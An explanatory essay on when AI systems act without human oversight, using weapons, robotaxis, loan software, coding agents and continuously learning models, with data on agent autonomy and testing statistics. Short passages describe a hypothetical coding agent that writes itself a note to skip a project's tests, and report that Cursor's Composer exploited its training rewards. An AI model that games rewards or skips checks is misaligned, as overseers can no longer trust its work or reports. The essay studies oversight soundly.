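# AI systems that act with no human in the loop: fixed and continuously learning systems, their predictability and who answers for them

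## What "off the loop" means

An AI system is off the loop when it decides and acts without anyone approving each action or being able to stop it. Examples include missile-defence guns in automatic mode, trading programs, lending software that rejects applicants outright, and coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write and run software on their own. Some of these systems use a model that its developers trained once and then froze, while others continue to learn during use. This difference affects how predictable a system is, when a regulator has to review it again, and who answers for the harm it does.

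Those questions also depend on what people could have done while the system was running. The usual terms for this come from control engineering and the armed forces, and even specialists use them in conflicting ways.

### The cycle and the person's place in it

A control system works in a loop. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, then reads the temperature again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" as early as 1965, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Soldiers more often think of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which the US Air Force pilot John Boyd drew from the dogfights of the Korean War.

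Marra and McNeil (2012), in *Understanding "The Loop"*, apply Boyd's cycle to a police drone over a busy highway. The camera records the traffic (observe), software works out which cars are speeding (orient) and picks one to follow or waits for more data (decide), and the drone follows the chosen car (act). A machine may repeat this cycle hundreds or thousands of times in one mission, with different rounds serving different tasks.

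The three positions a person can take come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on "killer robots", sorted robotic weapons by how much people have to do with their actions. For AI systems in general the terms come to this:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each action before the system carries it out.
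- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it in time.
- **Off the loop** (or "out of the loop"): the system decides and acts with no person approving, or able to stop, the individual action.

If a person in the loop does nothing, the system does not act, whereas if a person on the loop does nothing, the action goes ahead. Off the loop, nobody is in a position to approve or veto the action. Marra and McNeil point out that the choice between prior approval and a veto matters because research on default rules suggests that the default can change the outcome.

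Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the terms differently in *Humans in the Loop*. They consider anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make to be "in" the loop, including supervisors and people who contribute nothing useful. Their example of humans "off" the loop is hiring software that scans résumés and video interviews and rejects candidates without human review.

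The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) defines autonomous weapons without referring to a loop. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) noted of the directive's first version that the term covers weapons both with and without a supervisor. A gun that fires by itself while a sailor stands ready to switch it off is therefore autonomous under the directive and on the loop under the definitions above. Human Rights Watch has since also moved away from classifying weapons by the human's position relative to the loop. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

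### Ability, permission and the chance to step in

Much of the confusion about "off the loop" comes from conflating three things: what a system can do alone, which of those things its deployers allow it to do alone, and whether a person could step in while it does them.

What a system can do without a person often differs from how people use it. Crootof and colleagues warn against inferring human involvement from the engineering scale for self-driving cars. The scale's top level describes a vehicle able to handle all driving in all conditions, but a car at that level can still carry a person who keeps the option of driving. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a clearer example in the Altius drones of the US company Anduril. An Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, off the loop, but Anduril has marketed it as having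 an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice still makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts a person in the loop.

The Pentagon's glossary classifies weapons by a mix of ability, permission and the chance to intervene. A weapon is *autonomous* if it "can" select and engage targets, which describes its ability. It is *semi-autonomous* if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, which is closer to permission. It is *operator-supervised* if its design lets operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

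That last phrase contains a test of time, and the test applies well beyond weapons. A supervisor is on the loop only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm

with every interval running from the moment the action starts to go wrong. A stop button satisfies only one term of the sum. The time to notice grows when one person watches several machines, and Harris (2012), in *Out of the Loop*, reports that the US Air Force was planning in 2009 for a single pilot to control four aircraft within five to ten years. The right-hand side needs a judgement as well, since somebody has to say which damage counts as the harm.

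The US Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, is a borderline case. An operator certifies the target, but DiNapoli cites a former operator who said the job approaches the limits of human reaction. Human Rights Watch would count a weapon with so little supervision as effectively out of the loop, and it would also count as out of the loop under the timing test whenever the sum is too long.

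Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen cases in which US road-safety regulators found that Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. A driver who had been watching the road might have braked earlier, but one who was relying on the handover was only formally in control and had no time to act. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser treat this gap between apparent and actual human involvement as a problem in its own right.

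Passing the test is a minimum. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, doubts that being on the loop will give people any real capacity to reflect, question and halt a machine. Whether supervisors who have enough time use it well is a separate, empirical question.

### Four hard cases

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a card from a British training tool on the ethics of military AI, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the intercept. A person is in the loop for the choice of target but not for the guidance after launch. The Pentagon classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make the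 seeker likely to find only the targets they chose.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Horowitz imagines a successor that switches on a seeker after launch, looks for a target with computer vision and attacks what it identifies, and that no one can overrule. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, regards this as much the same situation with a smarter seeker, because a commander still authorised the use of force and an operator still fired. He is right about the decision to use force, but if the software picks the individual aircraft, target selection has moved from in the loop to off it, and that is the decision most people worry about. This change does not require modern AI. CSIS, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), describes Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles for up to nine hours, compares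 radar emissions with an onboard library and attacks the source of a match.

Remote staff who answer a robotaxi's questions but do not drive it are in the loop for only some of its actions. When the car stops at a blocked lane and requests permission to go round, a person is in the loop for that manoeuvre, but nobody is in the loop when it has to brake for a child who runs out. At 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel about 70 metres before a remote worker who needs five seconds to take in the video could respond. If the staff can also order the car to pull over, they are on the loop for problems that develop slowly, such as the car creeping into a closed road, provided they notice. They may well not, since the car's software determines when to send a question and sends none about a hazard it fails to recognise.

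A bank's software might refuse a loan, with an employee reviewing the refusal only if the applicant appeals. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes this as in effect a mandate for a human in the loop. That seems too generous. Crootof and colleagues would "arguably" count immediate human review before a decision takes effect, but here the refusal takes effect first. It is better to treat the refusal as a decision the system makes off the loop and the appeal as a separate decision made by a person. Whether the appeal comes in time depends on the harm. A month's wait does little harm to someone looking for a slightly cheaper mortgage, but someone who must pay for a house on Friday would lose it.

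Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a task at eleven at night, turns on automatic approval of its actions and goes to bed. The developer has the power to stop the agent but won't notice a problem for eight hours, and the agent can delete a database in seconds. Each command it runs overnight is therefore off the loop, however good the stop button is. But if the agent works on a separate copy of the code, and the developer reads the changes in the morning before any of them reach the product, a person is still in the loop for the decision to release them. Most of the harm could then happen only if the developer released the changes.

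### Which loop?

In each of these cases, whether a human was in the loop depended on the decision under discussion, and critics of loop language see this as a reason to abandon it. Crootof and colleagues use a lift as an example. If the task is moving the cabin to the requested floor, no human is in the loop, since lift operators have gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop.

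DiNapoli makes the same point about adaptive cruise control and the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman". With adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop for driving the car and on the loop for keeping its distance from the car ahead. The loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that takes general orders from a pilot flying nearby. One could say that pilot is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

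The ambiguity causes practical problems. In 2021 a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy obliged him to keep a human within the decision cycle. CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong", since neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. Horowitz was still correcting the same belief in 2025 and suggests that the Pentagon drop the "loop" vocabulary. In his view it blurs the difference between a commander's decision to authorise an operation and the control of a single weapon in flight, and it implies a continuous oversight that ordinary guided missiles have never had.

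Marra and McNeil argued in 2012 that it is too simple to say that humans are in or out of the loop, "full stop", because there are many loops and each kind should be treated separately. A law could let a drone complete by itself the cycles that end in flying through empty airspace, but require human approval for those that end in contact with people. On the British card, readers are likewise asked to define the loop they have in mind. Specifying the decision and the time span resolves most of the confusion. The driver using cruise control decides at the start of a trip whether to switch it on and supervises its braking from second to second, and these descriptions are consistent because they concern different decisions over different time spans.

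This removes the term's ambiguity but doesn't resolve all of the criticism. DiNapoli also objects that the loop sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as much as someone who understands the situation. The timing test partly resolves this objection for supervisors, but not for an approver who has plenty of time but no information.

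It also matters who decides which step counts as the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who argue that the European rule on automated decisions applies only to the last, significant step, so automated sorting earlier in the chain can fall outside it. Identifying the decision is even harder with general-purpose agents, because nobody can list in advance every decision they will face. The practical approach is probably to name classes of action, such as deleting, paying or sending, and to fix the person's position for each class.

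Naming the decision also avoids suggesting that "off the loop" means no people are involved. Engineers choose the training data and set how confident the software must be before it acts. A transport company tells its drivers to use the system, inspectors examine the crashes, and city officials lay out the streets. Crootof and colleagues describe this as "humans all the way down". People can also be directly involved in operating the system, as with the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980. When more missiles are coming in than an operator can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic mode. It then engages threats faster than a person could, but a commander authorised its use and the operator chose when to switch modes.

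Some conclude from such examples that a human is always in the loop. DiNapoli cites James Baker's argument that a human always writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. But that is true of every machine, so using the term this way doesn't distinguish one system from another. "Off the loop" is more useful if it describes only execution and leaves open how much control people had beforehand and how closely they check afterwards.

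Focusing on the people at the controls can hide the role of others, such as the system's designers. When the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy first blamed the crew. DiNapoli recounts that accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

### How long AI agents run without anyone stepping in

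Nobody publishes figures on human intervention for most systems, but coding agents are an exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on calls that other firms' software makes to its Claude models. The paper's basic unit for Claude Code is the turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

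The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic attributes it partly to users' growing trust and ambition, not only to better models.

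Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

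That may be right for many users, but an interruption in 9% of turns does not show that anyone was watching the other 91%. A 45-minute turn looks the same in the data whether the user followed every line or was away. The definition of "off the loop" depends on whether people could have stepped in, and the figures measure only how long they did not. The agent's own pauses also complicate the count. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and each question brings a person back into the loop at a point determined by the software.

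Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, leaving about 27% with no apparent involvement. The share with human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is least practical. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

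A Claude model classified the calls, and in manual checks it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share of unattended calls could be higher. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably safety tests. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where results are unusually easy to check.

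The turn-length data come from interactive sessions, so they would exclude jobs that start on a schedule with no user present, and they end in early 2026. Use has grown quickly since. According to a later Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Even if people supervised the same share of actions as before, the number of actions that nobody approves or watches would have risen as use grew.

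## Fixed systems and systems that learn in operation

Systems that act with no human in the loop can differ in whether they will behave next month as they do today. For example, a driverless tractor might pull trailers between the gate and the loading docks of a freight yard, with nobody monitoring its trips from a control room. Its software scores whatever the cameras and laser scanner detect ahead, from 0 (nothing there) to 1 (certainly an obstacle). The tractor brakes when the score reaches the manufacturer's threshold of 0.30.

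Both versions of the tractor leave the factory with a threshold of 0.30. The fixed version keeps that threshold until the manufacturer installs new software. The learning version adjusts it after every trip. It raises the threshold by 0.001 for each time the tractor braked and a closer scan found nothing, because needless stops hold up the yard. It lowers the threshold by 0.02 for each time a short-range sensor detected an object close to the moving tractor that the tractor had not braked for. After 100 trips with one needless stop each and no near miss, the threshold is 0.40. If a worker crouching behind a pallet then gets a score of 0.35, the fixed tractor brakes and the learning one drives on.

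### The two formulas

A fixed system follows the rule

aₜ = π(oₜ; θ)

In words, the action *a* at time *t* depends on what the system observes at that time, *o*, and on its parameters, θ, which are the numbers set during training. The policy, π, is the rule that determines the action from *o* and θ. θ has no time label because it stays constant during use. For the tractor, θ includes the threshold and all the numbers inside the obstacle detector.

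A system that learns in operation needs a second line:

aₜ = π(oₜ; θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ)

Here the next parameters depend on the present ones and on new experience, *e*, which covers what the system observed, what it did and the feedback that followed. Each set of parameters builds on the one before, so the current set depends on the system's whole history since deployment. Engineers normally write the update rule, U, in advance, so people chose the tractor's steps of 0.001 and 0.02 but not the value of 0.40.

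A fixed system can give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a model can answer the same question differently even when its parameters stay the same. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, also point to recurrent models, whose output depends on an internal state left over from earlier inputs. The same image can therefore produce different results at different times, even though the parameters haven't changed.

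### How systems learn while in use

The simplest form is the online supervised update, which works when the correct answer becomes known after the system has acted. Suppose the tractor's detector scores a shape at 0.6, the tractor brakes, and the closer scan finds a plastic bag. The software now has the image, the score it gave and the score it should have given, which is 0. It shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error:

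θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (gradient of the error)

The gradient shows how the error would change with each parameter, and η, the learning rate, scales the size of the step. The system can update after every example, but only once the correct answer is known. That takes seconds for a plastic bag and may take months for a machine that might break down. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied a slow case using maintenance data from the German engineering company Bosch. The data cover 25 product configurations over five years, with a new one roughly every ten weeks. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones still in operation.

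Bandit algorithms deal with choices among several options when the system sees the result only of the option it picks. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". If the tractor has three routes to a dock, a bandit algorithm keeps an average time for each, usually takes the fastest and now and then tries another. After each trip it updates one number:

new average = old average + (latest time − old average) / number of trips on that route

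If nine trips averaged 6 minutes and the tenth takes 9, the average immediately rises, but only to 6.3. The drawback is that the algorithm has to experiment in the real yard, because it learns nothing about a route the tractor never takes.

Reinforcement learning also covers cases in which an action affects what the system meets next, and in which the reward may come many steps later. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses it to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

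0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when the chance exceeds 25%. With one suggestion and one verdict, this is close to a bandit problem. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the edit and for jumps to other places in the code, where the model can make further suggestions.

The training method makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely. It requires user reactions to the current version of the model, because once the parameters change, the old reactions apply to a policy that is no longer in use. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took between an hour and a half and two hours.

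All these methods can use one machine's experience or a whole fleet's. If 50 tractors each learn alone, the yard ends up with 50 different systems. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect any identical systems to diverge in this way when they learn in different surroundings. In pooled learning, the tractors send their recordings to a server, which computes one update and returns it to all of them. In a variant called federated learning, each machine computes a change to the parameters itself and sends only that change. The pace of pooled learning depends on how fast the operator can collect experience and distribute the result. A tractor in the pool may change how it brakes at a dock it has never visited, because of what other tractors encountered there.

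Cursor pools learning in this sense, from a model that handled over 400 million requests a day. Pooling is harder when the operator can't see what happened. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the training server usually has no access to the user's environment, and that real use seldom produces a numerical reward. Instead it produces text, such as an error message. The paper's proposed method extracts lessons from that text, trains them into the model's parameters and redeploys the improved model to collect more.

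### Periodic release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divided adaptation into two stages in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*: learning, when the software learns how to change its behaviour, and updating, when the new version goes into use. A system that learns in operation goes through both stages without a person releasing the change, whereas in periodic release people release the new version after the learning stage.

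Most of the medical AI that the FDA had cleared by then worked this way. AuntMinnie's *FDA eyes new framework for AI that continuously learns* reported that year that manufacturers retrained their algorithms at intervals, then verified and validated each update by hand. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar cycle for language models. Signals from use lead to a plan and a round of training. The new version is then tested for anything the old one did better, followed by a release or a return to the earlier version.

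Periodic releases can use the same data and training algorithm as learning in operation, but testers examine the version that will run, and every copy stays at that version until the next release. A manufacturer of tractors with fixed software might collect three months of data on needless stops, find that a threshold of 0.40 would prevent most of them, and reject that threshold after testing it on recorded scenes that include crouching workers.

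### An agent that changes without retraining

The division between fixed and learning systems is clean as long as parameters are the only thing that can change. Agents built on language models often have a memory as well. The model's parameters stay constant, but the software around it provides a folder where the agent can save notes and "skills", which are instructions or short programs for later reuse. At the start of a task, the software places relevant notes in the text that the model processes before acting. During or after the task, the model writes new notes or edits old ones, and the next task begins with the altered folder. With *m* for the contents of the memory, the rules are

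aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = W(mₜ, eₜ)

The second line has the same form as the update rule for learning, with the memory in place of the parameters. But engineers usually write U as a formula, whereas W, the rule for writing to memory, depends largely on the model. The same constant parameters produce both the agent's actions and the notes that guide its later actions.

An agent that saves notes can change its behaviour without any change to its parameters. Suppose a coding agent working overnight runs a project's tests on Monday, and a network fault makes them fail twice. The agent saves a note that the tests are unreliable and that it can skip them for small changes. On Tuesday it gets a request just like Monday's, retrieves the note and finishes the job without running the tests.

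There are good reasons to keep calling this agent fixed. Its notes are part of the model's input, and a fixed policy can respond differently to different inputs. Emptying the folder restores the original agent, while undoing a change to billions of parameters requires a saved copy. People can also read the notes. Finally, nearly every machine stores some information. A lift, for example, records which buttons passengers have pressed. If stored information were enough to make something a learning system, hardly any system would be fixed.

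The lift comparison is weak, though, because a lift's record has a limited set of possible values and clears when the passengers get out. The agent's notes last beyond the task, can contain almost any text and can affect later tasks. If the developer tested the agent with an empty folder, the tests covered a different system from the one that runs six months later. If the agent deletes someone's database, the harm is the same whether a changed weight in the model or a sentence in the notes caused it.

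An agent that keeps notes in a memory folder is probably best described as a fixed model inside a system that adapts. *Recital 97*, in the introductory text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, says that a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how an agent's behaviour gradually drifts as it accumulates memories or retrieves different ones, with no retraining for an assessor to identify. To avoid this, a deployer can make the folder read-only and have a person review proposed notes before they take effect, so that the memory changes only in periodic releases.

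### How the definitions classify the agent

Technical standards and laws differ on which systems count as learning in operation. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which covers both the tractor and the coding agent. The standard's term for learning in operation is "continuous learning". Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the definition as incremental training of an AI system during the operation phase. The standard defines training as determining or improving a model's parameters. Writing a note does not determine or improve parameters, so the coding agent does not learn continuously. The learning tractor does if its threshold counts as a parameter, as it should.

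Article 3(1) of the AI Act focuses on behaviour, defining an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe adaptiveness as a self-learning capacity that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may give different results. The coding agent fits this description if "inputs" means what reaches the system from outside, since Monday's and Tuesday's requests were alike. That reading seems better because the agent produced the notes and the system stores them, though a lawyer could object that the notes are inputs too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

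The Act's definition can cover a system whether or not it adapts, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, but adaptiveness matters when a system changes after approval. The European Commission says that some optimisation software may fall outside the definition even though it adjusts itself, if the adjustments only improve its computing performance. The tractor's software could not be excluded on that ground, because its adjustment changes when the tractor brakes.

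Medical device regulation has the strictest definition of a fixed system. In the FDA's 2019 paper, a "locked" algorithm gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use. The coding agent fails the second condition. Many language models would fail the first even without a memory, because they choose words at random. An adaptive algorithm, by contrast, changes its behaviour through a "defined learning process". The tractor has such a process, which consists of two step sizes and the events that trigger them. The agent's developers define where it may write, but not which experience leads to which note, so it is doubtful that the agent is adaptive either.

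Later medical documents tend to describe learning as a change to a model's parameters. An ISO technical specification on machine learning in medical devices describes models that learn continuously from patient data and modify their parameters. That description does not cover the agent and its notes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), calls for manufacturers to track training data and model versions, especially for models that adapt where they are used. A manufacturer who tracked only the model version would have no record of what the agent's notes contained on the day of an accident.

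A tractor in which one parameter changes by thousandths counts as learning under all these definitions, while an agent that can acquire a new lasting behavior overnight does not clearly count under any of them, though it probably does under the AI Act. The definitions that depend on parameters suited systems that could change only through their parameters.

### Why most deployed systems have been fixed

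One reason is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that improves it on new examples can overwrite what it needs for old ones, and nothing in the new data corrects the loss. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. A tractor that spent the summer learning from dry asphalt could get worse at recognising people in snow, and its operator might not find out until winter.

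The obvious remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, or to retrain from scratch on everything. But industrial machines at Bosch generate so much sensor data that keeping it all and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible, according to Feuerriegel. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists other remedies, such as penalizing large changes to the parameters and changing the network's structure. It describes the underlying conflict as a dilemma between plasticity, which lets a system learn new things, and stability, which preserves what it has already learned. The remedies can work well within one domain. In the Bosch study, continual-learning methods predicted better than alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration, and they reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

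A network can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. Standard training methods did not solve the loss of learning ability, but the team could prevent it by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values, so it is not inherent in neural networks.

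Testing is probably the harder obstacle for systems that can hurt people. A test result applies only to the parameters tested. If 50 learning tractors each make 20 trips a day and adjust themselves after every trip, they produce up to 1,000 new versions a day. If each version needed a day on a test track, one day's work would require up to 1,000 days of testing. When a system adjusts only a single threshold, the manufacturer can test the whole permitted range in advance, but nobody can do that for billions of parameters. Fernández Llorca and colleagues noted in 2022 that safety certification applies to a particular version of a system, and that experts on vehicle regulation had reached a preliminary consensus against allowing any learning in operation.

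### Systems that learn from live use

Cursor is the clearest published example of a company training language models on live use at scale and releasing the updated models within hours. Cursor says most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. The first Tab model trained with the method described above made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

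In March 2026 the company extended the approach from single suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from users' sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's parameters, runs automated tests on the new version, and deploys it if the tests show no significant loss. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

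This is very fast periodic release if an engineer reviews the results and approves each change, up to four or five times a day, and learning in operation if software deploys every version that passes. Jackson and colleagues don't say which happens, writing that "we deploy the checkpoint" if the results are good. Either way, each version stays fixed for a few hours, and the tests catch only what their designers thought to measure. Cursor has had to correct its rewards after Composer found ways to exploit them.

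Research on the same idea has grown quickly, mostly using benchmarks. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own training material and then updated the model's parameters on that material. In Yin's *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), agents that recommend products extract lessons from their interactions and train them into the model. Performance improved over successive rounds on three benchmarks. *CLaaS* (2026) puts the learning behind a chat interface of the kind many applications already use. The service stores live interactions and updates the model in the background, so an application's behaviour could change even though its developers had altered nothing.

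Researchers still check whether these methods make a system forget what it could already do. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) compares a frozen agent with versions adapted in several ways, using a small open model from Google. It reports gains on the agent's tasks and results on seven tests of general ability, including mathematics, science and coding, because people also use such assistants for everyday conversation and would notice if their other abilities declined.

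Memory is much easier to add than live training, since a developer needs only a folder and a few instructions. Coding agents and chat assistants commonly carry notes from one session to the next, so change through memory, which parameter-based definitions miss, is probably already more widespread than the change through training that they cover.

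## How far a fixed system can be predicted

When a system's parameters are fixed, the relation between what it observes and what it does stays the same. If it picks its actions at random, the odds of each action for a given observation stay the same. This makes the system easier to predict, but how much easier depends on what someone wants to predict, and people use "predictable" for four different properties.

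### What "predictable" can mean

A system is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. It has a *known failure rate* if someone can state how often it goes wrong over many uses, such as once in 10,000 trips. Its actions are *foreseeable* if a person who sees the situation can say beforehand what the system will do. Its harm is *bounded* if someone can name a limit that the harm will not exceed.

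The fixed tractor's behavior in the freight yard is repeatable if its software contains no random step, but that doesn't make it foreseeable. The tractor brakes when its detector's score reaches 0.30, and nobody can tell by looking at a crouching worker whether the score will be 0.29 or 0.31. Engineers can't run the software on the exact image in advance because that image doesn't exist until the tractor gets there.

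A roulette wheel is the opposite case. The casino knows very precisely how often the ball lands on zero but can't predict any single spin. That would be enough for an actuary, but a worker about to walk in front of the tractor needs to know what it will do this time.

If a cart has no sensors and always drives straight ahead at the same speed, everyone in the yard can foresee what it will do. They still don't know how often it will hit something, because that depends on what people leave in its way.

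Harm can be bounded even when nothing else about the system is predictable. For example, a coding agent might work on a copy of a project, on a computer with no network connection and nothing else of value. Its developer can't predict its commands and may not know how often it fails, but the worst it can do is ruin the copy. This limit comes from the agent's surroundings, so it would also hold for a different model.

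### What a clean test record supports

Testing mainly measures the failure rate. Suppose every trip has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trips are independent of one another. The probability of *n* trips without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester with a clean record wants to know how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit follows from

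(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p* when *p* is small. After 30,000 clean trips, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the tractor fails on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a clean run of that length would happen about one time in twenty, and less often at higher rates. The confidence level describes how often the method misleads people, not the probability that this tractor is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

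Fifty tractors each making 20 trips a day complete 30,000 trips in a month. To support a failure rate below 1 in a million, they would need 3 million trips without a failure, which would take more than eight years. If one trip fails, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trips rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trips instead of 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

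The calculation assumes that the policy stays the same, that the test trips resemble the later ones, that the trips' results are independent of one another, and that testers notice every failure. Fixing the parameters guarantees only the first assumption. If the policy changed, the earlier trips might no longer be good evidence. Independence is particularly doubtful for a fleet. If all 50 tractors run the same software past the same stack of pallets all day, their 1,000 trips are closer to one trial repeated many times than to 1,000 independent trials.

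### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

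Some of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered required hundreds of billions of miles of driving. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the cars went on sale. Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, so their rate takes less driving to measure. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one reader of the report concluded from its graph that a million miles would be enough to measure the crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers for this to be true.

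Ten years later one company has driven almost the distance in question, on public roads and mostly with paying customers. Through June 2026 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
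|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| an airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| anyone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because the regulator estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

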